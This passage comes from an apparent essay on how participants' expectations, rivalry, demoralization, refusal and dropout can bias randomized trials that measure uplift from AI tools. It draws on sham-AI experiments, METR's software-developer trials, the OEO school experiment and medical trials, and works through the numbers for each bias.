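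The clicking task comes from Fitts' law, a standard model of how long it takes to point at something. A target is harder to hit if it is far away or narrow:

difficulty = log₂(2 × distance / width)

Dividing difficulty by the time taken gives a measure, in bits per second, that combines speed and accuracy. The students averaged 5.54 with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the supposed AI. These differences were not significant. Students with higher expectations did no better than the rest, although higher expectations had gone with better performance among the puzzle-solvers.

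The results are close to those of the letter experiment, although the two seem to conflict. The largest difference between the mouse conditions was about 1%, similar to the gain in response time that Kloft and colleagues found, and 28 people are too few to detect an effect that small. Both experiments are compatible with a tiny benefit from believing in an AI, or with none.

### Risk and self-assessment with a sham tool

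Expectations may affect people's choices more than their speed. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, studied risk-taking with a card game. Players turned over cards one at a time to collect points, knowing that a losing card would take away 250 or 750, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk. Each player wore a cap of electrodes. The researchers claimed that, for half of the game, an AI was using the cap's readings to tune an inaudible sound that sharpened the player's thinking, but they actually played no sound.

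The 27 players in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the sound and 347 without it. On average, anticipating this help had no clear effect on how many cards they turned over, although the paper's subtitle says it increases risk-taking. Only players who expected a large benefit took more risks when the sound was supposedly on. As with the word puzzles, the researchers didn't assign players their expectations, so some other trait of the more optimistic players could be responsible. This is weak evidence that an average can hide a reaction among the most enthusiastic users.

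Participants also tended to keep believing in the tool after using it. The card players still thought afterwards that they had done better with the sound. In the mouse experiment, students rated the supposedly AI-assisted mouse no better on standard workload and usability questionnaires, but in interviews many described it as smoother or faster. An uplift trial that reports participants' comments could therefore leave a more favourable impression of the AI than one that reports only their ratings.

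### From short tasks to long ones

Together, the sham experiments are fair evidence that believing they have an AI's help doesn't make people much better at a task. Kosch and colleagues point to similar results outside computing, where people who thought they had taken Ritalin, a drug that improves concentration, expected to perform better but didn't. There are exceptions, such as an experiment cited by Kloft and colleagues in which computer-game players performed worse after hearing discouraging things about the delay in the game's responses.

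But participants in the sham experiments had few ways to act on what they believed. They couldn't spend extra time on a puzzle with a 45-second limit. The supposed AI worked in the background, so they couldn't ask it a question, hand part of the work to it or skip checking its answer. A biologist writing a protocol over 16 hours can do all of these things. The experiments therefore test whether belief improves performance at a given level of effort, and provide very little evidence on whether it changes effort or reliance on the tool.

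The results are also hard to apply to experts because most participants were volunteers doing an unfamiliar task with little at stake. An expert has her own standards for judging an AI's answers, and over several hours she can correct a mistaken first impression, as some novices in Hong and colleagues' trial seem to have done over several weeks. But the longer she works, the more decisions a mistaken impression can affect. Studies of professionals are a better guide to which effect matters more.

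### Relying on the tool too much

People who are free to ignore a tool should rarely do worse for having it, as long as they can tell when it helps, which someone who expects too much of it can't do. Suppose a biologist would score 8 out of 10 for a section on a method she knows well, and the AI's draft would score 6. If she expects the AI to score 9, she will let it write the section and lose 2 points. Participants in the control group can't make this mistake because they don't have the AI.

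She may also check the AI's draft less closely than her own, or stop working once it looks complete. All of this lowers the AI group's scores, so high expectations can make a trial underestimate how much the AI could help someone who judged it accurately. This is the opposite of the bias Welsch describes.

The best evidence on this from professionals doing their own work is METR's trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

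The developers listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Then, for nearly every task, the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. This produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour.

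Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not produce the result, but the trial was still open, so they knew when they had AI.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter | 37 minutes |
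| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% longer | 71 minutes |

After months of using the tools, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about as much time as they had predicted, but it had slowed them down. A trial that relied on their opinions would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

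The measured figure allows for the difficulty of the tasks. Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The effect of AI, e^β − 1, came to 0.19. The plain averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 0.19 estimate corrects for this. The developers made their forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI, so their reactions to the assignment can't have distorted the correction.

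Developers reported their own hours, but poor timekeeping does not explain the slowdown either. On tasks with screen recordings, it was 24% by their reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. Tasks that they expected to take longer also usually did, with correlations of about 0.6. They probably misjudged how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. People can thus know which of their work went well and still be wrong about what a tool contributed. The word puzzles showed a similar pattern. In every group, people who rated their own performance highly had usually solved more puzzles, but a false story about AI could still shift the ratings.

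The developers don't seem to have been careless. Three-quarters reported reading every line of code the AI wrote, and all said they had to modify it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew another developer would usually review their work, and the projects had strict standards. This is some evidence that professionals keep checking when someone else will examine the result.

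Their overconfidence was clearer in the tasks they gave the AI. One developer reported losing at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and writing the code himself. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers knew best, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues warn that these comparisons between types of task are tentative because the trial was too small to test many of them reliably.

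### Whether expectation could explain the slowdown

If the developers had worked harder with AI because they believed in it, they would have finished those tasks sooner, so their enthusiasm can't explain the slowdown and may have hidden part of it. Expectation could have lengthened the tasks only by leading developers to use AI where it didn't help or to work at a gentler pace.

Becker and colleagues list over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The other four are the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about each project. Over-optimism affected how often developers used the AI, while the AI's weaknesses determined how much time they lost on each attempt, so over-optimism would do little harm with a tool that nearly always worked. The trial can't show how much of the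 19% slowdown came from each cause.

The developers were also already optimistic before the trial. After it, 69% kept using Cursor, so they would presumably have overused AI in their ordinary work as well. As with the farmers' extra work, whether this counts as bias depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform.

Taking part in the trial caused some of the overuse, and that is an error whatever decision the result is used for. Several developers said that participating had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. Becker and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this affected the result. In the main discussion, they find no clear difference between developers who used AI normally and those who experimented with it or used it as much as possible. But in the caption to their chart of the same data, they describe a greater slowdown among the experimenters and heavy users.

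The developers may also have given up some speed for comfort. One said that using AI "felt like less effort" and another that he "didn't really think about some of the problems", though a third noticed no difference. In the screen recordings, developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was allowed. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. If they did ease off, they benefited from AI in a way that completion time doesn't measure.

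Higher ambition is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour of work when they had AI, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Those who thought AI had led them to do more than the original task were slowed down less than the others, but they should have been slowed down more if extra work had caused the delay.

Becker and colleagues conclude that features of the experiment probably weren't the main cause of the slowdown, though they can't rule out some influence. That seems right. The trial is strong evidence that experienced professionals can be confidently wrong about a tool, but it doesn't establish how much of the slowdown their confidence caused.

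The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. Coding tools have become far more capable since then, so the figure does not show how they affect developers' speed today. METR published a follow-up in February 2026, but according to *Vibe Coding*, METR called the new evidence "very weak" because of selection problems. With better tools, handing a task to the AI is less often a mistake, but a user who has seen it succeed many times may be less likely to catch the occasional failure.

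Biologists in a written trial would have fewer chances than these developers to notice such failures. Developers can run their code, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the project. Participants in Anthropic's protocol trial ran no experiments, so a failed one couldn't alert them to a missing step. If a participant trusted a polished draft and stopped early, her score would be lower, but she might still report that the AI had helped a great deal.

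## Extra effort in the group without AI

A biologist in the control group who knows that others have AI may work harder to compete with them, a reaction called compensatory rivalry. In 1979, the social scientists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell listed it among the threats to a trial. Cook and Shadish (1994), in *Social Experiments*, explain it as a response to status. When a trial openly gives one group less, people in that group may try to prove that they don't deserve the lower standing.

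When participants without AI work harder to compete with those who have it, the uplift estimate is too low. In a control group as small as Anthropic's, one or two such participants are enough to shift the average.

It is also called the John Henry effect, after a steel driver in American folklore who raced a steam-powered drill that was going to replace him and his fellow workers. He won the race but died of the exertion.

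### The school experiment behind the name

In 1972 Gary Saretsky applied John Henry's name to an experiment in American schools. During the 1970–71 school year the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), a federal anti-poverty agency, hired six private firms to teach reading and mathematics to children from low-income families who were far behind in both. The firms' pay depended on test results. One firm guaranteed that its older pupils would advance by 1.5 grade levels, where 1.0 is roughly a year's progress for an average pupil. For each subject, it earned nothing if a pupil fell short, $82.50 if the pupil reached the guarantee, and $15 for each further 0.1 of a grade level.

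The experiment cost about $6 million and involved about 27,000 pupils in 18 school districts, according to *Evaluation Of The Office Of Economic Opportunity's Performance Contracting Experiment*, a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. Control pupils attended other schools in the same districts and had their usual teachers. OEO reported average gains for five school grades in each subject, and the two groups never differed by more than 0.2 grade levels. The largest difference favoured the control pupils. OEO concluded that the firms had done no better than ordinary schools.

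Saretsky suggested that the control teachers had masked the firms' success by working harder than usual. In the World Bank's *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?*, the economist David McKenzie describes Saretsky's two pieces of evidence. Mathematics scores in the control schools were well above those of the two previous years, and project directors said in interviews that the control teachers were "out to show that they could do a better job than those outsiders".

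The motive is plausible, since GAO found that staff in several districts were openly hostile to the firms. But the interviews only record the directors' opinions of the teachers and don't show how the teachers taught. McKenzie points out that scores could also have risen because of other reforms or a more able year group.

The groups were also badly matched. OEO had planned to assign schools at random, but it gave the firms the weakest schools in each district and looked for similar ones as controls. In the ninth grade, control pupils started the year 0.8 grade levels ahead in reading. GAO noted that pupils who start ahead tend to progress faster, so the control schools could have done well without extra effort.

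Nobody monitored the control schools, which makes Saretsky's claim almost impossible to check. Their teachers could have drilled pupils for the tests or changed their lessons in other ways. In nine of the ten districts with figures, the youngest pupils had longer reading lessons in the control schools than in the experimental schools. The average was about an hour and a half, compared with one hour. The difference could reflect rivalry or the normal timetable.

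The starting scores allow a rough test of whether control pupils made unusual progress. If control pupils began the seventh grade at 5.0 in reading and the eighth at 5.6, the ordinary gain in a year was about 0.6. The table compares the ordinary gain with the control pupils' gain during the experiment, for the three grades where GAO's figures allow it.

| Grade | Reading: ordinary year | Reading: actual gain | Mathematics: ordinary year | Mathematics: actual gain |
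|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Only the eighth grade did better than the benchmark. The comparison is crude because it uses different children and counts a summer holiday as part of the ordinary year. Still, there doesn't seem to have been a general surge in the control schools. Some teachers may have made a special effort that averages over 18 districts would hide.

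The firms' disappointing results can also be explained without rivalry. The firms earned only a third of the maximum payment for their own pupils' test results, which teachers in other schools could not have affected. Garfinkel and Gramlich (1973), in *A Statistical Analysis of the OEO Experiment in Educational Performance Contracting*, corrected for the poor matching and for errors in the first round of tests, and concluded that the firms could not greatly improve results. GAO doubted that any statistical method could reliably correct the mismatch. Even a perfect correction for starting scores would not show whether teachers worked harder because the firms were there. Saretsky's explanation therefore remains possible, but the experiment is poor evidence for it.

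### Later examples

Saretsky's *The John Henry Effect* (1975) described four evaluations in which he believed the effect had occurred. Cook and Shadish also wrote that researchers had observed rivalry in social experiments. McKenzie, however, thought the effect is mostly not a big deal. People apply for many jobs, loans and programmes that don't work out, so missing one more may be only a momentary disappointment. When someone on a course he was teaching asked for a case from development economics, he couldn't think of a good one, and he ended his article by asking readers for a "killer example".

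He made an exception for large programmes that could change someone's life, and he allowed that researchers may have found little rivalry because they had seldom tried to measure it. Since so few have looked, the lack of findings is weak evidence that rivalry is absent.

Theory doesn't settle the direction either. *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments* (Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which people repay good treatment with effort and bad treatment with less of it. Control participants in the model feel badly treated and work less hard. The model has no term for wanting to win, so it can't produce rivalry even if rivalry occurs in real trials. Aldashev and colleagues also quote a definition of the John Henry effect that covers both control participants who compete and those who slack off, so a report of a "John Henry effect"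 in economics may mean the opposite of what Saretsky meant.

### When rivalry is likely

Participants without AI will compete with the AI group only if they know about the comparison, see it as a contest and have something to lose.

Researchers sometimes reveal the treatment to the control group by advertising for volunteers. Cook and Shadish describe a university that wanted to study multiracial student housing but had too few white volunteers to assign places at random. The next year the researcher publicised the scheme to attract more. After such publicity, people who apply and miss out know exactly what they have missed. In a trial of AI, this can happen without publicity, because a biologist who is told she may not use chatbots will probably guess that somebody else can.

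Researchers can still avoid confirming the guess. *Action Plan to enhance self-management and early detection of exacerbations in COPD* (Trappenburg, Koevoets and colleagues, 2009) describes a planned trial with Dutch lung patients, half of whom would get written instructions for dealing with flare-ups. The team told all the patients that the study had a second purpose, which they would learn only when it was over, partly to prevent rivalry and demoralization among those without the instructions. An ethics committee approved the procedure. Researchers running an AI trial could similarly tell the control group that they were studying how biologists write protocols with ordinary internet resources, and reveal the rest afterwards.

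Saretsky thought that control participants react when an innovation threatens their job, salary, status or accustomed way of working. The teachers of 1970 faced a real threat, since the firms were being paid to do their work. The table shows how the three conditions apply to these teachers and to participants in AI studies.

| Who | Knows about the comparison | Feels like a contest | Has something to lose |
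|---|---|---|---|
| Control teachers in the OEO experiment | Probably | Yes, against outsiders paid by results | Job and status |
| An expert who knows that she is the human benchmark for an AI system | Yes | Yes, directly against the machine | Professional standing |
| A control biologist in Anthropic's protocol trial | Not reported | Less, since her rivals would be other biologists | Some pride |
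| A control novice in the trial by Hong and colleagues | Yes | Little | Little |
| A METR developer on a task without AI | Yes | Little, since he also works with AI | Little |

These are judgements about the settings. Nobody has measured how the participants felt.

Experts whose scores serve as the human baseline for an AI benchmark are the closest match to John Henry, because they are in effect ranked against a machine. The virology experts compared with OpenAI's o3 are one example. An expert who knew about the comparison in advance would have good reason to try harder, and that extra effort would make the AI look weaker relative to people than it is.

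Uplift trials prompt less of this extra effort. A control participant is competing, if at all, with colleagues who have a tool, and the published group average doesn't reveal her score. Her job also doesn't depend on three days of protocol writing. The risk would be greater if her employer ran the trial to decide which staff to replace, or if she expected colleagues to see her score.

### Three things that look like rivalry

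Control participants may work hard simply because researchers are watching. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) summarises four systematic reviews of how taking part in research affects behaviour. The reviews mostly found small, inconsistent effects, and the studies they covered had substantial weaknesses. If being observed raises both groups' scores by the same amount, the difference between the groups does not change.

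McCambridge and colleagues warn that observation may not raise both groups' scores by the same amount. Suppose the AI group would average 95 out of 100 unobserved and the control group 60. Observation could add 10 points to the control group's average but at most 5 to the AI group's, because the task is so easy with AI that scores are already near the maximum. The difference would then fall from 35 to 30, as it could if rivalry made the control group try harder, even though everyone responded to the observers in the same way.

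The extra effort can also come from staff. Cook and Shadish call it compensatory equalization when administrators who dislike the inequality between groups give the control group something extra. GAO mentions a control school that ran a special programme for its weakest pupils. This was equalization if the school started the programme because it had been left out of the experiment, but not if the programme was already part of its ordinary teaching. In an AI trial, a coordinator who felt sorry for the control group might point a stuck participant to a useful review article. Such help lowers the estimated effect of AI, as rivalry does. Researchers can prevent it by keeping staff from knowing who is in which group, but this doesn't stop participants from trying harder out of pride.

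Control participants may also get hold of the tool, which Cook and Shadish call treatment diffusion. Four of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues did so. Like extra effort, diffusion lowers the estimated benefit of AI if the tool helps. A control participant who tries harder out of rivalry still shows what people can do without AI, though at an unusual level of effort, but one who secretly uses a chatbot does not. McCambridge and colleagues use "compensatory rivalry" for control participants who seek help outside the trial, so in a medical paper the phrase may mean this rather than extra effort.

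### Whether a determined control group is the better comparison

If participants without AI work harder than they could sustain, their scores are misleading for decisions about ordinary laboratory work. A biologist can give up her evenings for three days to beat the people with AI, but hardly for a year, so short trials are more prone to this problem than long ones. If competition made staff work harder permanently, the improvement would be real, but it would come from the competition and would not be evidence against the tool.

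In trials about misuse, there is a serious argument that extra effort in the control group makes the trial more realistic. Attackers are presumably determined, so a control group trying its hardest may resemble them more closely than one making a normal effort.

But the relevant comparison has both groups at full effort, and rivalry changes only one of them:

relevant uplift = AI score at full effort − control score at full effort

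uplift measured with rivalry = AI score at ordinary effort − control score at full effort

Suppose experts making an ordinary effort score 60 points with AI and 50 without, and experts making a full effort score 68 and 58. The uplift from AI is 10 points at either level of effort. If only the control group makes a full effort, the trial measures an uplift of 60 − 58, or 2 points. The missing 8 points are what the AI group would have gained by trying as hard as the control group.

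The error disappears if the AI group is already working as hard as it can, or if more effort wouldn't improve its work because the AI does nearly everything. In the second case, full effort would give 60 with AI and 58 without, and an uplift of 2 would be correct for a determined attacker. The reply therefore depends on one of these conditions being true, which researchers would have to establish separately. If they haven't, a highly motivated control group is a reason to motivate the AI group equally rather than to trust the estimate.

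Rivalry also has limits as a stand-in for an attacker's motivation. A biologist may work until the sixteenth hour out of pride, but an attacker could continue for months, repeat failed steps and look for help. Their goals also differ, since the biologist wants to score well against other people and the attacker needs the procedure to work.

### What AI trials have recorded

No published trial of AI assistance in medicine, law, programming or biology appears to have isolated rivalry. A few have recorded something relevant.

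Both groups in the novice trial reported similar effort, which is evidence against strong rivalry there. It is weaker evidence about experts, because they have professional standing to defend.

If METR's developers hurried through the tasks without AI, that could explain part of the slowdown measured with AI. They were idle for less of the time on the tasks without AI, but perhaps only because they had no AI to wait for or rely on. Telling these explanations apart would require recordings of the same developers from before the trial. Rivalry seems unlikely, though, because they believed AI was speeding them up.

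*Randomized Field Trials and Internal Validity* (McMillan, 2007) lists participants' reactions among eight threats to trials in education and recommends enough monitoring to judge whether each is plausible in a given study. To detect extra effort caused by rivalry, researchers would need to start monitoring before anyone knows their group. All participants would do a similar task without AI while the researchers logged their working hours, breaks, searches and revisions. The researchers would then tell some control participants that another group had AI, and tell the rest nothing about it.

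Rivalry would appear as longer hours, more searching and higher scores among control participants who knew that others had AI, compared with those who didn't know, after adjusting for how each had worked before. The change would probably be largest in people who had said at the start that AI threatened their profession. Comparing the control group's searches with the AI group's wouldn't reveal rivalry, because people without a chatbot have to look things up somewhere else. If the informed control participants worked longer but scored no better, their rivalry wouldn't have biased an uplift estimate based on scores.

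## Demoralization, refusal and dropout in the group without AI

Some control participants lose interest instead of competing when they miss out on the AI, a response called resentful demoralization. Aldashev and colleagues quote Cook and Campbell's suggestion that factory workers might retaliate by producing less, and that teachers or pupils might "lose heart".

A person who doesn't want to work without AI can try less hard, leave part of the work unfinished, drop out, or refuse to enter the trial. The effect on the uplift estimate depends on whose results go missing and whether that happens before or after random assignment.

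Imagine a trial that draws on three equally common kinds of biologist:

| Biologist | Score without AI | Score with AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Strong | 60 | 70 | 10 |

The true average gain is 20 points. The trial finds it only if everyone takes part and works normally:

| What happens | AI group's average | Control group's average | Estimated uplift |
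|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes part and works normally | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Control participants try less and lose 5 points each | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| Weak control participants drop out | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Strong control participants drop out | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak biologists refuse to enter the trial | 65 | 50 | 15 |

Dropout can halve the estimate if weak participants leave, or raise it by half if strong ones do. Weak participants may leave because they are struggling, and strong ones because they have better uses for three days. Some researchers count everyone who leaves as scoring zero, which raises the estimate in both cases, to about 27 if the weak participants leave and 40 if the strong ones do.

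Refusal is different because people who refuse never enter either group, so the two groups remain comparable. The average gain of 15 is correct for the biologists who took part, but too low for biologists in general, because those who would have gained most refused. In a real profession, the people with most to gain may be practised AI users instead of weak performers, but their refusal would also lower the estimate. A trial could also lose sceptics who expect little from AI and don't want to use it, which would raise the estimate if they are right.

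### METR's second trial with developers

The best evidence of refusal comes from METR's second trial with software developers, which began in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that the results were unreliable because so many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

The trial had 57 developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new ones, with a median of ten years' experience. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, but cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a long series of steps without supervision.

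| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no effect. Based on conversations with participants, METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. The earlier figure of 19% longer and the later figure of 18% shorter also aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers only the 10 original developers who came back.

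A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI. One from the first trial felt torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said in a survey that they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial paid $50 an hour, so such a task would have earned $1,000 without AI and $100 with it, but the developer still didn't want to risk being assigned to do it without AI.

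METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI and thinks the pay cut probably contributed. Everyone in the second trial received the lower rate, so the results can't show how much each cause contributed. Expectations had certainly risen, since respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later.

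METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's benefit because these refusals removed the developers who were most optimistic about AI and the tasks on which developers expected it to help most. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit and 50% on those they withhold. If they withhold a quarter of their work, AI saves them 15.5% overall, almost four times what the trial would find. The real error could be much smaller. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of tasks, and METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected.

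The lower-bound argument also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. Developers in the first trial were wrong about AI's overall effect, so their judgement is somewhat doubtful. But a developer who overrates AI on every task may still rank the tasks correctly, knowing, for example, that AI suits a long, routine job better than an obscure bug. The lower bound is therefore plausible, but the trial hasn't established it.

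METR also noticed problems that could move the estimate in other directions. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, or produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more or less documentation. A comparison of completion times misses these differences.

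### Withheld tasks and unfinished tasks

Some developers submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if they weren't allowed AI. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR regards this as a less severe problem than withholding, but it can make the two groups of tasks less comparable in a way that withholding can't. Unfinished tasks drop out after random assignment and only from the group without AI, whereas withheld tasks are missing from both groups.

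For example, suppose developers expect every task in a set to take two hours. Half take one hour with or without AI. The other half run into problems and take three hours with AI and five without. The averages are two hours with AI and three without, so AI saves a third of the time. But if developers abandon the problem tasks whenever they can't use AI, the recorded average without AI falls to one hour, and AI appears to double the time. METR's first trial adjusted for developers' forecasts of how long each task would take, but that adjustment wouldn't help here because the forecasts are all the same.

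The bias would go the other way if developers gave up on quick, dull tasks and finished the interesting ones. METR doesn't report which kind they left unfinished, so the direction of the bias is unknown. In a trial that scores the work instead of timing it, missing sections usually earn no marks, so unfinished work by the control group raises the estimated uplift.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It is also considering giving everyone the same fixed task, so that developers can't choose what to submit. METR has since piloted this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), where every participant had an AI model. Another option is to assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. METR expects that developers would then withhold fewer tasks but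 be more likely to refuse to take part at all, and that a real effect would be harder to detect.

The biology trials already use a fixed task and assign people, rather than individual tasks, to groups. Participants can't choose their tasks, so they can't bias the results by withholding some of them. They can still decline the invitation, leave on the second day or hand in an incomplete protocol.

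The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested correcting for dropout by reweighting, which means counting some of the remaining participants more heavily to stand in for those who left. If half of the weak control participants drop out, each one who stays counts twice. This works only if those who left would have scored about the same as those who stayed, and people who quit because they were demoralized probably differ from those who didn't. Paying for good work might keep more people in the trial, but Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives may also tempt the control group to cheat.

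### Disappointment and lost habit

One of METR's developers compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. An expert who works with AI every day may do worse without it even if she is fully motivated. She may be out of practice at searching the literature, or may have organised her notes and methods around a tool she no longer has. These problems are separate from disappointment at not getting AI, but both lower the control group's score.

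The effects of lost habit and disappointment can be separated in principle. For example, a biologist who had kept in practice would score 50 without AI and 60 with it. After a year of relying on AI, she would score only 44 in her first days without it, and disappointment at her assignment lowers her score by another 4 points, to 40. The trial's measured uplift is the difference between 60 and 40, or 20 points. Of those, 10 are what AI adds for someone in practice, 6 come from lost habit and 4 from disappointment.

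Only the last 4 points she lost are a reaction to her assignment. She would have lost the other 6 even if she had never heard of a second group and her internet connection had blocked the chatbot. Her undisturbed score without AI is therefore 44, and the undisturbed uplift is 16.

Whether those 6 points belong in the estimate depends on the alternative to having AI. A laboratory director who wants to know how much an outage next week would reduce performance should include them. Someone deciding whether to train new scientists with or without AI should leave them out, because scientists trained without AI would never have come to depend on it. For misuse, it depends on the attacker. An attacker who has always used AI would be at a disadvantage without it at first, but could get back into practice over months of work, which a participant can't do in 16 hours.

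Paskov and colleagues say the underlying difficulty is choosing a control condition when AI is already part of everyday work. They recommend that researchers state which technology or way of working the AI replaces. Working with only the internet is normal for a scientist who never uses AI, but it takes a tool away from one who uses AI daily. A trial that includes both kinds of scientist therefore averages two different comparisons.

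Scientists' loss of practice at working without AI could also distort comparisons between years. If they come to rely on AI more, an internet-only control group may score lower in each new trial, which would raise measured uplift even if the models didn't improve. A developer tracking uplift from one model to the next could mistake that rise for progress in AI.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The Uber remark is better evidence of reluctance than of lost skill, since someone who usually takes taxis can still walk as fast as before. METR has published the data from both of its trials, but comparing them would not reliably show whether the returning developers had become slower without AI. The developers were withholding some of the tasks they least wanted to do unaided, which would make them look faster than they were.

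### What disappointed patients did

*Patient preferences and performance bias in a weight loss trial* (McCambridge, Sorhaindo and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 14 participants from a trial of 381 overweight adults in Camden, London. The trial offered half of the 381 a year of one-to-one support from trained advisers and the other half usual care from a family doctor. Most of the interviews took place within weeks of participants learning which group they were in. All 6 in the support group were satisfied, and 7 of the 8 in the control group were disappointed at missing out.

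These people were disappointed because most had joined to get a new kind of help, and they already had usual care. One woman was "totally disgusted" and felt that nobody wanted to help her. She said she had put on weight since her last visit. But another control participant, who had wanted to be in what she called the favoured group, decided to take control of her weight herself. A third went to see their doctor to find out what was on offer. Disappointment can therefore lead people to give up or to try harder, which makes it a poor predictor of what someone will do next.

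McCambridge and colleagues found no strong evidence that these reactions had biased the trial in one direction. The trial had found no difference in weight loss between the groups. The researchers note that rivalry is the main worry after a null result, and demoralization after a positive one. Their evidence comes from a few questions in half-hour interviews about other matters, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses.

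Control participants in a trial with stroke patients had similarly mixed reactions. The trial randomly assigned 45 people to 12 weeks of group exercise training or to usual care with an advice booklet. Norris, Poltawski and colleagues (2019), in *Hope and despair*, interviewed 10 people from each group about six months later. Six of the ten control participants were not greatly concerned about missing the training, and some were relieved because they disliked exercise or didn't want to attend classes twice a week. The other four reacted badly, and one of them left the trial because of it.

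The same small control group showed rivalry as well as demoralization. Four of its ten participants became more active. One immediately joined a gym. Another worked with his carer to set his own goals and exercises, and the carer wanted to prove that "you don't need expensive trainers".

The patients who got the training were all glad of it, and four said they might have dropped out if they had been in the control group. Only one of the interviewed controls had dropped out. People may overestimate how strongly they would react, but those who leave a trial may also be less willing to be interviewed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' larger review found more dropout among patients who knew they were untreated than among blinded controls.

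Biologists in an AI trial have less at stake than people desperate to recover from a stroke, so they would probably be less disappointed to be assigned to the control group. Their disappointment still depends on why they joined. Someone who volunteered to try a powerful new model loses her main reason for taking part, whereas someone who came for the fee still gets paid.

### How preferences divide between the groups

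Random assignment gives each group the same mix of preferences, but not the same mix of satisfied and dissatisfied people. Strayhorn (2021), in *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials*, illustrates this with a trial comparing a drug with psychotherapy, in which 80 of the 100 patients want the drug and 20 want the therapy. Each group of 50 will contain about 40 people who wanted the drug and 10 who wanted the therapy, so about 80% of the drug group get the treatment they wanted, compared with about 20% of the therapy group.

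The argument carries over directly to AI. If a share p of participants want the AI, and each disappointed person scores d points lower than she otherwise would, the bias is:

bias in uplift = d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1)

The first term is the average loss in the control group. The second is the average loss in the AI group, where the disappointed participants are those who would have preferred to work without AI. If 80% of participants want AI and each disappointed participant loses 5 points, the trial overstates uplift by 3 points. The bias is zero if preferences are evenly split and disappointment lowers scores by the same amount in both groups, but Strayhorn doubts that the loss is equal. The formula also assumes that disappointed people always do worse, which the interviews with patients contradict.

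Strayhorn concludes that when a trial can't be blinded, random assignment may lose its advantage over letting people choose. If participants all get the group they want, the groups should be about equally hopeful. Researchers would then compare each person's result with a statistical prediction of how that person would have done without the treatment.

For AI trials, this probably replaces one bias with a worse one. Scientists who choose AI are likely to be better at using it and may differ in age, field and ability, and no prediction can account for traits nobody measured. The size of the bias Strayhorn wants to remove is also uncertain, since systematic reviews cited by McCambridge and colleagues disagree about whether patients' preferences affect trial results. A less drastic step is to ask participants which group they hope for before assigning them. Researchers could then at least see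 whether disappointed participants did worse than people in the same group who had no preference.

### Why the method of assignment matters

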